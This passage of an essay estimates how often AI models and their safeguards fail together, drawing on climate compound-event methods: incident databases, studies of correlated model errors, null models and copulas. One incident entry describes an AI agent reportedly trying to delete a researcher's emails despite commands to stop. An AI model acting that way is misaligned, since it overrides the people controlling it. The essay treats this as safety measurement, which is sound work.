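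These figures assume independent observations, but filings from one firm are not independent because they come from the same staff with the same habits. To allow for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of filings per firm and ρ is the correlation between two filings from the same firm. With 100 filings from each of 250 firms and a correlation of 0.1, the 25,000 filings provide about as much information as 2,300 independent ones.

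Planting errors can reduce the sample needed. The joint probability is the rate at which the model makes up cases, multiplied by the rate at which the lawyer skips the check when the model has made up cases. Suppose the second rate is 10%. Planting made-up cases in 225 filings would measure it with a relative standard error of 20%, and about 2,500 ordinary filings would measure the model's error rate with the same precision. Multiplying the two estimates gives the joint probability with a relative standard error of about 28%, using about 2,700 filings in total. Waiting for natural joint failures would take about 12,500 filings to reach the same precision.

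But the planted errors have to be where the model tends to make errors. Suppose the model invents cases mainly in obscure areas of law, and lawyers skip checks mainly there too. If errors were planted at random across all filings, the test would show lawyers skipping 1% of the checks instead of 10%, and the two failures would wrongly appear independent.

### How climate researchers get larger samples

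Climate researchers need thousands of years of weather data, so they simulate it. A large ensemble consists of many runs of one climate model, all with the same physics but slightly different starting conditions. Weather is chaotic, so the runs soon diverge, and each becomes a different history that the same climate could have produced. *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events* pools 100 runs of the years 1950 to 1980, for a total of 3,100 simulated years. If heat and dryness were independent, a season would be both hot and dry in 1% of years. With this much data, the researchers could map where the combination is more common.

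The individual runs show how misleading a short record can be. Over southern Asia, the estimated frequency of hot, dry seasons ranged from 2% to 6% across the middle 90% of the 31-year runs. In single locations, it could range from about 0% to 10%. For three dry years in a row in central North America, the estimates differed by a factor of 12. On average across all land, it would take 132 years of data to estimate the frequency of hot, dry seasons as precisely as 31 years allow for hot seasons alone.

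Short records can also produce false trends. In the same simulations, the frequency of simultaneous droughts in the world's soybean regions could rise or fall a lot by chance between two successive 31-year periods. An AI developer who compares a handful of joint failures before and after an update could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the update.

Bevacqua and colleagues also simulated 1,600 wheat-growing seasons. France and Germany both had one of their worst 10% of harvests in 63 of those seasons, about four times the 16 expected if the two countries' harvests were independent. At that rate, a real 40-year record would contain one or two such seasons on average and would have a 20% chance of containing none, assuming the years are independent of each other.

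Large ensembles provide plenty of simulated weather data, but researchers also need records of damage, and these are still poor. *Towards usable compound event research* (Kornhuber, Bevacqua and colleagues, 2026) reports that disaster databases often assign each event to a single hazard, even though a tropical cyclone, for example, does damage through wind, rain and storm surge. EM-DAT, a widely used international database, allows several hazards per event, and one analysis classed about 19% of its disasters as involving more than one. The true share is probably higher, because EM-DAT often lists a multi-hazard disaster as several separate events. Disaster databases also tend to omit small recurring events and slow ones such as drought. They record dates and places inconsistently, so it can be hard to tell whether two events coincided. Insurers have useful data on losses but often keep it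 private.

Kornhuber and colleagues want databases to link related hazards instead of listing each one alone. A database for the French Alps already does this for landslides, avalanches and floods.

### What AI incident databases can provide

AI incident databases have similar gaps. They contain only what somebody reported, and nothing like a weather record exists to compare them with. *CDEP Agent* (2026) concerns droughts that end in sudden heavy rain. It starts with the events that a detector finds in weather data and examines how many of them anyone outside climate science noticed or reported. This comparison is possible because weather stations and satellites record the rain whether or not it does any damage.

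The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July 2026. Atherton's four roundups covering August 2025 to July 2026 add up to 466 new entries. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects news reports automatically, is much larger, with about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. However, it includes hazards that have not caused any harm. One December entry is a warning by Elon Musk that AI could lead to human extinction, and one from September is a study in which AI agents in a simulated environment developed their own shorthand.

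Neither collection records how many times people used the systems, so we can't turn its counts into rates. The OECD does show incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more coverage. But this measures what journalists write about. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, notes that reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. AI use was also spreading, so we can't infer from this increase whether each use became riskier. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the counts for past years also change as editors add old incidents.

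The editors' research also affects what the database contains. Entries 1513 to 1524 all concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched the local news for earlier ones. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. An analyst looking for harms that cluster in time and place would find a strong cluster here, but it would be a result of Atherton's search.

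Another bias is that the database is most likely to miss joint failures in which every safeguard failed. At least four of the entries from May to July 2026 concern lawyers whom courts sanctioned over false citations, while one concerns a tribunal that reportedly relied on false citations. These counts can't be used to estimate how often courts catch such errors. When a court catches a made-up case, it often leaves a public record, but when both the lawyer and the court miss it, there may be nothing to report unless someone finds the error later.

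The mix of incidents is another limitation. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries in the AI Incident Database, labels 51% of them as intentional harms. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. This data could help with a study of fraud, but most of it has little bearing on whether a model and its filter fail together.

Some entries describe more than one failure. In one, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop, so both the agent and the means of stopping it seem to have failed. Atherton's roundup puts each incident under a single theme, so an analyst would have to read the reports to find such combinations. Researchers have written an algorithm that searches EM-DAT for disasters that occurred close together in time and place and may be related. A similar algorithm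 for AI incidents could look for those that involve the same model, if the reports name it.

### Mandatory reports and developers' own data

Mandatory reporting should eventually reduce dependence on news coverage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't use these reports for statistics yet, because individual reports are exempt from public records requests and the office's first anonymised summary isn't due before January 2027.

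The numbers will probably be small because the law sets a high threshold. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include how much people used the model or which safeguards failed together. Reports under the European code of practice are better on this last point because they should include the chain of events and any safeguards that failed.

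California's rules may still change. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a September order for new safety rules, which followed alarm over rogue AI incidents. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere. The reports would be much more useful for estimating joint probabilities if the form had two more questions, one on the volume of use and one on other failures at the same time.

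Developers have the best data. Their logs can show how often people used a model, how often a filter intervened, and which requests got past both. But developers usually publish only a selection of incidents or a summary of tests, without the number of uses, and they have an obvious interest in how the results look. Failures found before release seldom reach the public databases, and only 2% of the incidents in the MIT tracker occurred before deployment. Insurers' loss data have a similar problem. Developers could partly solve theirs by publishing four totals for each model and filter: how often both failed, only the model failed, only the filter failed, and neither failed. These totals would give the marginal and joint failure rates without revealing any user's requests. Developers would still have to check a random sample of outputs by hand, since logs don't show errors that nobody noticed.

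Benchmark logs, which record each model's answer to every question in a test, are much easier to obtain. A benchmark may have thousands of questions, the denominator is known exactly, and anyone with the logs can count how often two models fail on the same question, as researchers have already done. But benchmark writers choose questions for reasons such as difficulty, so the failure rates may be far from those in ordinary use. Most benchmarks also test a model alone, without the filter or person that would check its work.

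### Whether simulation can replace an ensemble

A developer can also simulate a whole deployment, with a million tasks if necessary, and record every joint failure. This has one advantage over a climate ensemble, because the developer can run the actual AI model and filter, whereas a climate model only approximates the atmosphere. If both failures happen inside software and the tasks are a fair sample of real ones, repeated runs should give a good estimate of the joint probability, at least until the next update.

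A simulation is harder to trust when it has to include people, such as the lawyer and the judge in the citation example. Climate models rest on physical laws that scientists have tested in many other settings, which gives some reason to trust them about weather that nobody has seen. No comparable laws describe when a tired lawyer will skip a check. A language model playing the lawyer has learned from patterns in text, which makes it more like an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of a full climate model. Kornhuber and colleagues warn that emulators struggle with the most extreme values and can miss complex relationships between parts of the system, and an estimate of rare joint failures needs both. They also describe a test of four AI weather forecasts, none of which reproduced the magnitude of a severe event.

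Running the simulation more times doesn't solve this. The runs in a climate ensemble produce new weather as they diverge, but a thousand runs on the same 100 filings mostly make the estimate for those filings more precise. If one language model plays both the lawyer and the judge, both may overlook the same made-up cases, and the simulation will show a dependence between their errors that might not exist in real courts.

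Climate researchers have a similar problem because their models differ. *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events* compares seven climate models and finds that the differences between them are the main source of uncertainty about hot, dry seasons in a world 3 °C warmer. More runs of any one model would not reduce this uncertainty. AI developers could likewise use several language models to simulate people, and report how much the results disagree.

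The climate researchers also accept a simulated extreme only if the processes that produced it make physical sense. They suspect a model is biased if even a large ensemble can't produce events as extreme as those on record. Both checks have rough AI equivalents. Someone who knows the courts could read the simulated joint failures and judge whether people would behave that way. The simulation should also be able to produce known incidents, such as the tribunal ruling.

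A trial with real users is a stronger test, but only for failures that are fairly common. Suppose a simulation predicts a joint failure in 1 of every 100 filings, and a trial with 3,000 independent filings finds none. The simulation predicted about 30, so its rate is clearly too high. If it instead predicts 1 in 10,000, the expected number in the trial is 0.3, and finding none would be unsurprising whether the true rate were half the predicted rate or twice it.

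## Measuring whether AI systems fail together

Researchers have compared the errors of hundreds of AI models, mostly using benchmark logs. They usually find that models fail together more often than independent models would, but they disagree about how much of the excess needs a special explanation.

Much of this work concerns algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes this as the tendency of models that share components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs. Other researchers use the term to mean that everyone making a certain kind of decision uses the same algorithm. The worry is similar in both cases. If one bank's model wrongly turns someone down, every other bank's model may do the same.

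### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used three datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For the third dataset, they asked 20 models to score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

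When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on the HELM leaderboard. Models that picked a wrong answer at random would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models, even if different companies had made them. One pair on HELM, a Google model and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

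These percentages measure how often two models agree when both fail, not the joint probability of failure. Two models could fail independently and still agree whenever both fail, if every question has one tempting wrong answer. But agreement matters when someone uses one model to check another, because comparing their answers exposes an error only if the answers differ.

Newer evidence from law also suggests that models fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted. Including weaker models may explain some of the vote's lower accuracy.

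### Applicants whom every firm rejects

Kim and colleagues also used the résumé scores to simulate hiring. Up to 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its language model ranks highest. If the firms' rankings were independent, an applicant's chance of getting no interview from 20 firms would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none, because every firm would choose the same quarter.

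The 0.3% is a strange standard for the models because it describes firms that rank applicants at random. Firms with perfect judgement would also tend to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues accept that excluding some applicants may be fine if their résumés are a bad fit, but the 20% figure doesn't distinguish those applicants from good ones whom all the models underrate.

The results also change when each firm can hire only one person. In a second simulation, with 60 applicants and 30 firms, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when every firm used the same model, because those the model ranked highest received several offers and could choose between them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that someone will be rejected everywhere, and they conclude that it is less of a problem than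 its critics suppose. Correlated errors can therefore exist without making applicants worse off on average, although a good applicant whom every model underrates still loses out.

### Errors in forecasting

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across pairs of models.

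The models' training data may have included some of the outcomes, because the questions closed between 2019 and 2025 and Spiro used 2025-era models. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models gave the correct answer with near certainty. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the full set, so obvious leaks don't explain the result. The filter would miss a leak that reached only one or two of the models.

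I think there is a bigger problem with the baseline.

Both models' errors include the outcome, so when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. If two forecasters independently guessed at random the probability of heads for each of a series of coin flips, with guesses centred on 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. Kim and colleagues subtract the same human rating from every model's score for a résumé, so their measure has a similar weakness.

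Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. That comparison is fair only if the human figures come from equally unpredictable questions and errors measured the same way. A better method would measure how far each model departs from a good crowd forecast and whether the models depart from it together.

Whatever the reason for the correlation, averaging the three forecasts removes little of the error. Spiro estimates that together they are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. The previous section's correction for related observations gives about 1.2, using a correlation of 0.77.

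Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors, which would make human review a weaker check. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, Spiro found no significant shift in human forecasts towards the models' forecasts beyond what movement towards the truth would explain. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

### Newer models and other tasks

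Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on judging which of two AI responses is better, a task closer to that of a safeguard. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs are both wrong on nearly 5%, instead of 0.64%.

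Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Among six leading models, the correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for three versions of Google's Gemini. Smaller models with publicly available weights shared few errors with the leading ones (a correlation of 0.07), but they made many more of their own. A vote of all six leading judges and five smaller ones was right on 91.5% of pairs, while a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3%.

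Wrong reference answers could account for part of the correlation. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and each judge independently makes a real mistake on 4% of pairs. Each judge will appear to be wrong on about 8% of pairs, and the correlation between their apparent errors will be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference answers at random and found little change, but they did this for the smaller models, which make so many mistakes that a few wrong reference answers have little effect on the correlation. Wrong reference answers might also help explain why the more accurate models agreed more in Kim and colleagues' data.

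*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of a single model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that using models from different companies may add less independence than one would hope.

Software experiments can show why programs fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake.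 To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, they used the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared across different programming languages and AI tools.

Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

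Nogueira and colleagues also found that 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary tests, and 71.8% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The difference may not mean much, because they used about twice as many edge-case tests per problem, and more tests make the same correlation easier to detect.

Their stronger models had more distinctive failures than their weaker ones, which is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. The two studies measure different things, since a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. It is too early to assume that better models always fail together more, or always less.

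Pairwise results also don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all tasks, and every pair fails together on a quarter, as they would if their failures were independent. All three could still fail together on a quarter of the tasks, or on none of them. Chen (2026) therefore counted group failures directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 models in the study got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong, or 5.2%. Because there were so few cases, the 95% range is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

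### How much is just difficulty?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question whether results like these show excess dependence at all. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. To say that models agree too much, a researcher needs a null model, which describes how much the models would agree without any special dependence between them. Kim and colleagues' null model treats every wrong answer as equally likely, so it doesn't account for some questions being harder than others or some wrong answers being more tempting.

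Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability that model j gets item i right is

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how hard the item is, and aᵢ is how strongly success on the item depends on ability. The function Φ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the method can account for tempting wrong answers. The null model assumes that the models' results are independent given θⱼ, aᵢ and dᵢ. Jo and colleagues subtract the predicted probabilities from the actual results and check whether the differences are correlated.

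Giving every item the same difficulty made the models appear strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. Letting difficulty vary across items made the correlation much weaker, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real dependence, because the researchers have to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model in the data misses a question, the method treats it as a hard question. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models did not appear correlated. The correlation became visible when they added other companies' models, some of which did well where OpenAI's did badly.

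Two explanations remain for the weak correlation on HELM. The models may be nearly independent once difficulty is fixed, or they may be so similar that their shared mistakes look like difficulty. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which is right. The Hugging Face data cover more varied models and give better evidence of some real monoculture. Those models form two clusters, which correspond more closely to who developed the models than to skill in particular subjects.

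Jo and colleagues also prove that statistics alone can't establish whether models fail independently, because for any pattern of joint failures, there is a null model under which the failures are independent. For example, if two copies of a model are identical, we can sort the questions into those both copies get right and those both get wrong. Within each group, every result is certain, so learning one copy's result adds nothing to what we know about the other's, and the copies count as independent. This null model removes the dependence by listing the failures. The same method works for m models with at most 2ᵐ groups, one for each possible combination of failures. A second theorem shows that if a series of increasingly flexible null models comes to fit the data perfectly, the remaining correlation between any two AI models shrinks to zero.

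So a researcher has to decide on other grounds what a null model may explain away. Jo and colleagues recommend using theory to choose several reasonable null models, testing a varied set of AI models, and checking whether the results differ between null models.

Two other studies use different baselines. Hossain and colleagues measured the difficulty of each pair of responses using the smaller judges, so that the leading judges' shared mistakes could not affect the measure. The correlation among the leading judges barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is some evidence that difficulty does not fully explain the correlation. It is not strong evidence, because the two groups' errors were only weakly related, so the smaller judges may be a poor guide to what the leading judges find hard.

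In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, then combined this with the pair's overall error rates to predict how often the two would give the same wrong answer. On average, pairs did so more often than predicted. However, because the prediction uses overall error rates, it doesn't account for some questions being hard for every model.

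### The cause of joint failures and the harm they do

Difficulty can link two models' failures just as it linked a model's and a filter's in the earlier example. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and each model fails on 1% of the easy tasks and 19% of the hard ones, independently once difficulty is fixed. Each fails on 10% of tasks overall, so independence predicts that both fail on 1%. The correct figure is

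½ × (1% × 1%) + ½ × (19% × 19%) = 1.81%

The AI systems fail together almost twice as often as expected under a null model that ignores difficulty, but no more often than expected under one that includes it.

The same figures could have a different cause. Suppose all tasks are equally hard, but a gap in the models' shared training data makes both fail on about 1% of them. On the rest, each model fails independently about 9% of the time. Again, each model fails on 10% of tasks overall, and both fail on 1.81%. The table shows what two possible remedies would do in each case.

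| Share of all tasks on which both models fail | If some tasks are harder | If the models share a gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 1.81% | 1.81% |
| Replace one model with an equally accurate one that finds the same tasks hard but lacks the gap | 1.81% | 1% |
| Have people do half the tasks, starting with any hard ones | 0.005% | about 0.9% |

The null model helps in choosing a remedy, because the right remedy depends on why the models fail together. It doesn't change how many failures get past both models today. Similarly, in the Dutch floods, the link between rain and storm surge might largely disappear if we compared only days with the same weather pattern, but the water would be just as high. An estimate of harm should therefore use the full joint failure rate, including the part that difficulty explains.

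That rate applies only to the mix of tasks that produced it. If one task in ten were hard, instead of half, the same two models would each fail on 2.8% of tasks and would both fail on 0.37%. Joint failures would be rarer, but they would be 4.7 times as common as they would be if the models failed independently, up from 1.8 times. An assessor who wants to apply benchmark results elsewhere should measure failure rates separately for easy and hard tasks, then combine them using the mix found in actual use.

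It can also be hard to tell whether models fail together because a case is difficult or because their training data share a gap. Cohen and colleagues consider a small group of qualified people missing from the data that several firms use to train their models. If the group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model may then reject the group's members, and an analyst who looks only at those models could easily class them as difficult cases. Retraining on the same sample won't fix this, because the sample lacks the necessary information.

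### Severe harms in real use

Benchmarks normally count all errors equally, and most wrong answers in a quiz would do little damage. The tendency of AI systems to fail together can change with the severity of the error, so a correlation measured across thousands of minor errors may be a poor guide to whether systems share the few that could kill someone. Statisticians call dependence at the extremes tail dependence.

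The test format also affects how often models appear to fail together. Chen compared the same 79 science questions in two formats. At least one model got each multiple-choice question right, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them were wrong on 10 questions (12.7%). A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so errors shared by those judges could have affected the count. When dozens of models choose from a short list, at least one will often guess right. Most real uses of AI are closer to writing an answer than to choosing one, so multiple-choice tests may make joint failures look too rare.

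Most of these studies also compare models doing the same job, not a model and its safeguard. Kim and colleagues come closest to testing a safeguard when they use one model to grade another. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. But it was grading quiz answers, not looking for dangerous behaviour. None of the studies measures whether the alignment techniques that Dung and Mai compare fail together.

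Attackers also make joint failure hard to assess. A benchmark estimates how often models fail on a fixed set of questions, while an attacker searches for inputs that defeat every safeguard and can reuse one that works. Two safeguards might fail together on only one in a million ordinary requests and still offer little protection against someone who has found an input that defeats both.

Finally, benchmark logs usually don't show simultaneous failures. If a faulty update hit every hospital using the same scan-reading model on one morning, the harm would depend partly on whether the hospitals had another way to read scans and how quickly someone noticed, neither of which the model's answers to test questions would show.

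## Fitting a joint distribution with copulas

The benchmark studies count how often two models fail on the same question. That works when every answer is either right or wrong, but many harms also vary in size. Suppose a company lets an AI agent make thousands of payments a day, and a few are always wrong. Each day the company records the largest wrong payment and how many hours passed before anyone noticed it. The company can usually recover even a large sum if staff notice within minutes, and it loses little if a small one goes unnoticed for a week. Its big losses come on days when a very large wrong payment goes unnoticed for a very long time. Climate researchers would use a copula to estimate how often such days occur.

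### Sklar's theorem

Let F(x) be the probability that the day's largest wrong payment is at most x dollars, and G(y) the probability that the delay is at most y hours. These are the two marginal distributions. Let H(x, y) be the probability that both are true on the same day. Sklar's theorem, which *A two-component copula with links to insurance* (2014) states formally, holds that for any joint distribution there is a copula C such that

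H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

F turns a payment into a percentile. If a wrong payment of $40,000 is larger than the worst one on 99% of days, then F(40,000) is 0.99. The copula takes the percentiles of the payment and the delay, and gives the probability that both are at or below those percentiles. Everything about dollars and hours is in F and G, and everything about how payments and delays go together is in C. If both quantities are continuous, only one copula fits. (With yes-or-no data, many do.)

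If payments and delays are independent, C(u, v) = u × v. If they always rise and fall together, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v. Risk assessors mostly want the probability that both quantities exceed some level, which is

P(both exceed) = 1 − u − v + C(u, v)

This calculation starts with all days, subtracts those when the payment was not extreme and those when the delay was not extreme, then adds back the days it subtracted twice. If both thresholds are set at the 99th percentile, the share of days when both are extreme is 1 − 0.99 − 0.99 + 0.9801, or 0.01%, under independence and 1% under perfect dependence.

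The theorem is useful because it lets people estimate the parts separately. The company might have five years of data on delays but have recorded both variables only in the last year. It can use all five years to estimate G and only the last to estimate C. If an update makes large wrong payments rarer, the company can replace F and keep G and C. But that assumes the update did not change the dependence, which does not follow from the theorem.

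### From records to a copula

Copulas are easy to misuse, and *Copulas for Hydroclimatic Analysis* (Tootoonchi, Sadegh and colleagues, 2022) explains their assumptions and limits for climate researchers who found them confusing. Mistakes can start with the data. Researchers often study extremes by pairing each year's highest values of two variables, but those values may come from different months. *Estimating Concurrent Climate Extremes* (Huang, Monahan and Zwiers, 2021) found that in 100 simulated years at a place on the Pacific coast of North America, the wettest day was also the windiest in only 9. It recommends picking one variable, finding its extremes, and recording the other variable at the same moment. The company does this by recording the delay for its largest wrong payment, but starting from the longest delay instead could give a different answer.

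Trends can also make two variables look related when they aren't. If the company's business doubles, wrong payments and delays may both grow, even if they are unrelated from day to day. Laimighofer and Formayer (2024), in *Climate change contribution to the 2023 autumn temperature records in Vienna*, removed the long-term trend from 249 years of temperatures before fitting anything.

The next step is to fit a marginal distribution to each variable, and a poor fit here affects everything after it. Albernaz, Otiniano and colleagues (2026), in *Joint return levels of maximum temperature and minimum relative humidity*, studied heat and dry air in Brasília. They split ten years into blocks of 64 days and took the highest temperature and lowest humidity from each. The humidity values had two peaks, but the standard curve for extremes has only one. For a temperature of 36.5 °C and a joint return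 period of ten years, the standard curve put the humidity threshold at 12.2%, and a two-peaked curve put it at 11.4%. (Their hottest and driest days may also be weeks apart, which is the problem Huang and colleagues describe.)

To study the dependence, the analyst converts each observation to a percentile, either with the fitted marginal or by ranking. If 500 days of data are ranked, the largest payment gets 500/501, the second largest 499/501, and so on. Ranking is safer when the fitted marginals are doubtful, because their errors then can't distort the estimate of dependence.

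Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. A pair of days agrees if the day with the larger payment also had the longer delay, and disagrees if it had the shorter one. Tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. For example, if the delays on five days, in order of payment size, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth, then eight of the ten pairs agree and two disagree, so tau is 0.6. A tau of 0 means no overall tendency either way, and 1 means identical rankings. *Efficient Bayesian estimation for flexible panel models for multivariate outcomes* (2017) points out that ordinary correlation detects only linear relationships. Ordinary correlation would also change if the company measured payments on a logarithmic scale, while tau would not.

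### Copula families and tail dependence

Tau doesn't determine the copula. Many copulas have the same tau but differ in where the agreement occurs. Analysts usually choose from a few standard families, each with a formula that they can adjust to match the data. *Design loads for wave impacts* (2025) gives the formulas that link each family to tau:

| Family | Copula | Parameter for a given tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
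| Gaussian | Converts percentiles to scores on a bell curve, then uses a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ | ρ = sin(π × tau / 2) |
| Student t | The same, with a heavier-tailed t distribution | As for the Gaussian, plus a number of degrees of freedom |
| Clayton | (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ) | θ = 2 × tau / (1 − tau) |
| Gumbel | exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)) | θ = 1 / (1 − tau) |

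The main difference between them is tail dependence. *Boosting Distributional Copula Regression* (2022) defines the upper version as

λ = limit, as q approaches 1, of P(Y is above its q-th percentile, given that X is above its own)

If λ is 0.4, a day with an extremely large wrong payment has about a 40% chance of an equally extreme delay, and that chance stays near 40% however extreme the payment. If λ is zero, the chance falls towards zero as the payment gets more extreme. The Gaussian copula has λ = 0 unless the correlation is perfect. The Gumbel copula has upper tail dependence only, the Clayton has lower tail dependence only, and the Student t has both.

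Suppose the company gives each day's payment and delay severity scores, and tau between the scores is 0.5. Then ρ = 0.707 for the Gaussian and t copulas, and θ = 2 for the Clayton and Gumbel copulas. When both scores are at the same percentile u, the Gumbel formula with θ = 2 simplifies to u^√2. At the 99th percentile this is 0.9859, so the chance that both scores exceed that level is 1 − 1.98 + 0.9859, or 0.59%. The table gives the results for all the families.

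| Copula | Both above the 99th percentile | Both above the 99.9th percentile | Upper tail dependence λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| Clayton | 0.029% | 0.0003% | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.27% | 0.017% | 0 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.43% | 0.041% | 0.40 |
| Gumbel | 0.59% | 0.059% | 0.59 |

Every row except independence has the same tau and marginals. With one pair of scores a day, the Gaussian copula predicts that both will exceed the 99th percentile about once a year, and the Gumbel about twice a year. That difference is perhaps tolerable, but at the 99.9th percentile, the Gaussian predicts a joint extreme every 17 years and the Gumbel every five years.

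The Clayton row shows how much the direction of the scale matters. The Clayton copula concentrates dependence among low values. If the company reversed both scores, so that low numbers meant severe, and fitted the same copula, the chance of two scores in the worst 1% would be 0.71%, 24 times the current 0.029%. Analysts can rotate a copula to put the dependence in whichever corner they need. Albernaz and colleagues had to do this because heat in Brasília goes with low humidity. Without rotation, their Clayton and Gumbel copulas fitted no better than independence.

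*NatPar* (2026) shows the financial effect in a model of climate insurance. Its simulation replaces a Gaussian copula with a t copula while keeping the correlation between regions fixed. More of the most extreme losses then fall on the insurer instead of its customers, although no single region's weather becomes more extreme.

Knowing why two quantities are related can help in choosing a copula family. On a busy day the agent may make slightly larger errors and staff may take slightly longer to check them, which would link ordinary values more than extreme ones. A failure of the cloud provider that runs both the agent and the staff's monitoring tools would leave most days unaffected but produce very large values of both at once, so a family with upper tail dependence would be the better guess.

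### Choosing a family and testing its tail

Researchers usually choose a copula by fitting several families and comparing them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC falls as the fit improves and rises with each added parameter, so lower is better. Albernaz and colleagues fitted 28 candidate copulas to about 57 pairs of values. A rotated copula from the less common Tawn family had the lowest AIC, at −47.0. Several others scored −43.3, and the Gaussian copula scored −27.5.

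AIC measures fit across the whole distribution, and nearly all the data are in the middle. A copula family can have the lowest AIC because it describes ordinary days well, yet still be wrong about the extreme ones. So it's worth checking the tail separately, by counting how often both values exceed a high percentile and comparing the count with the copula's prediction.

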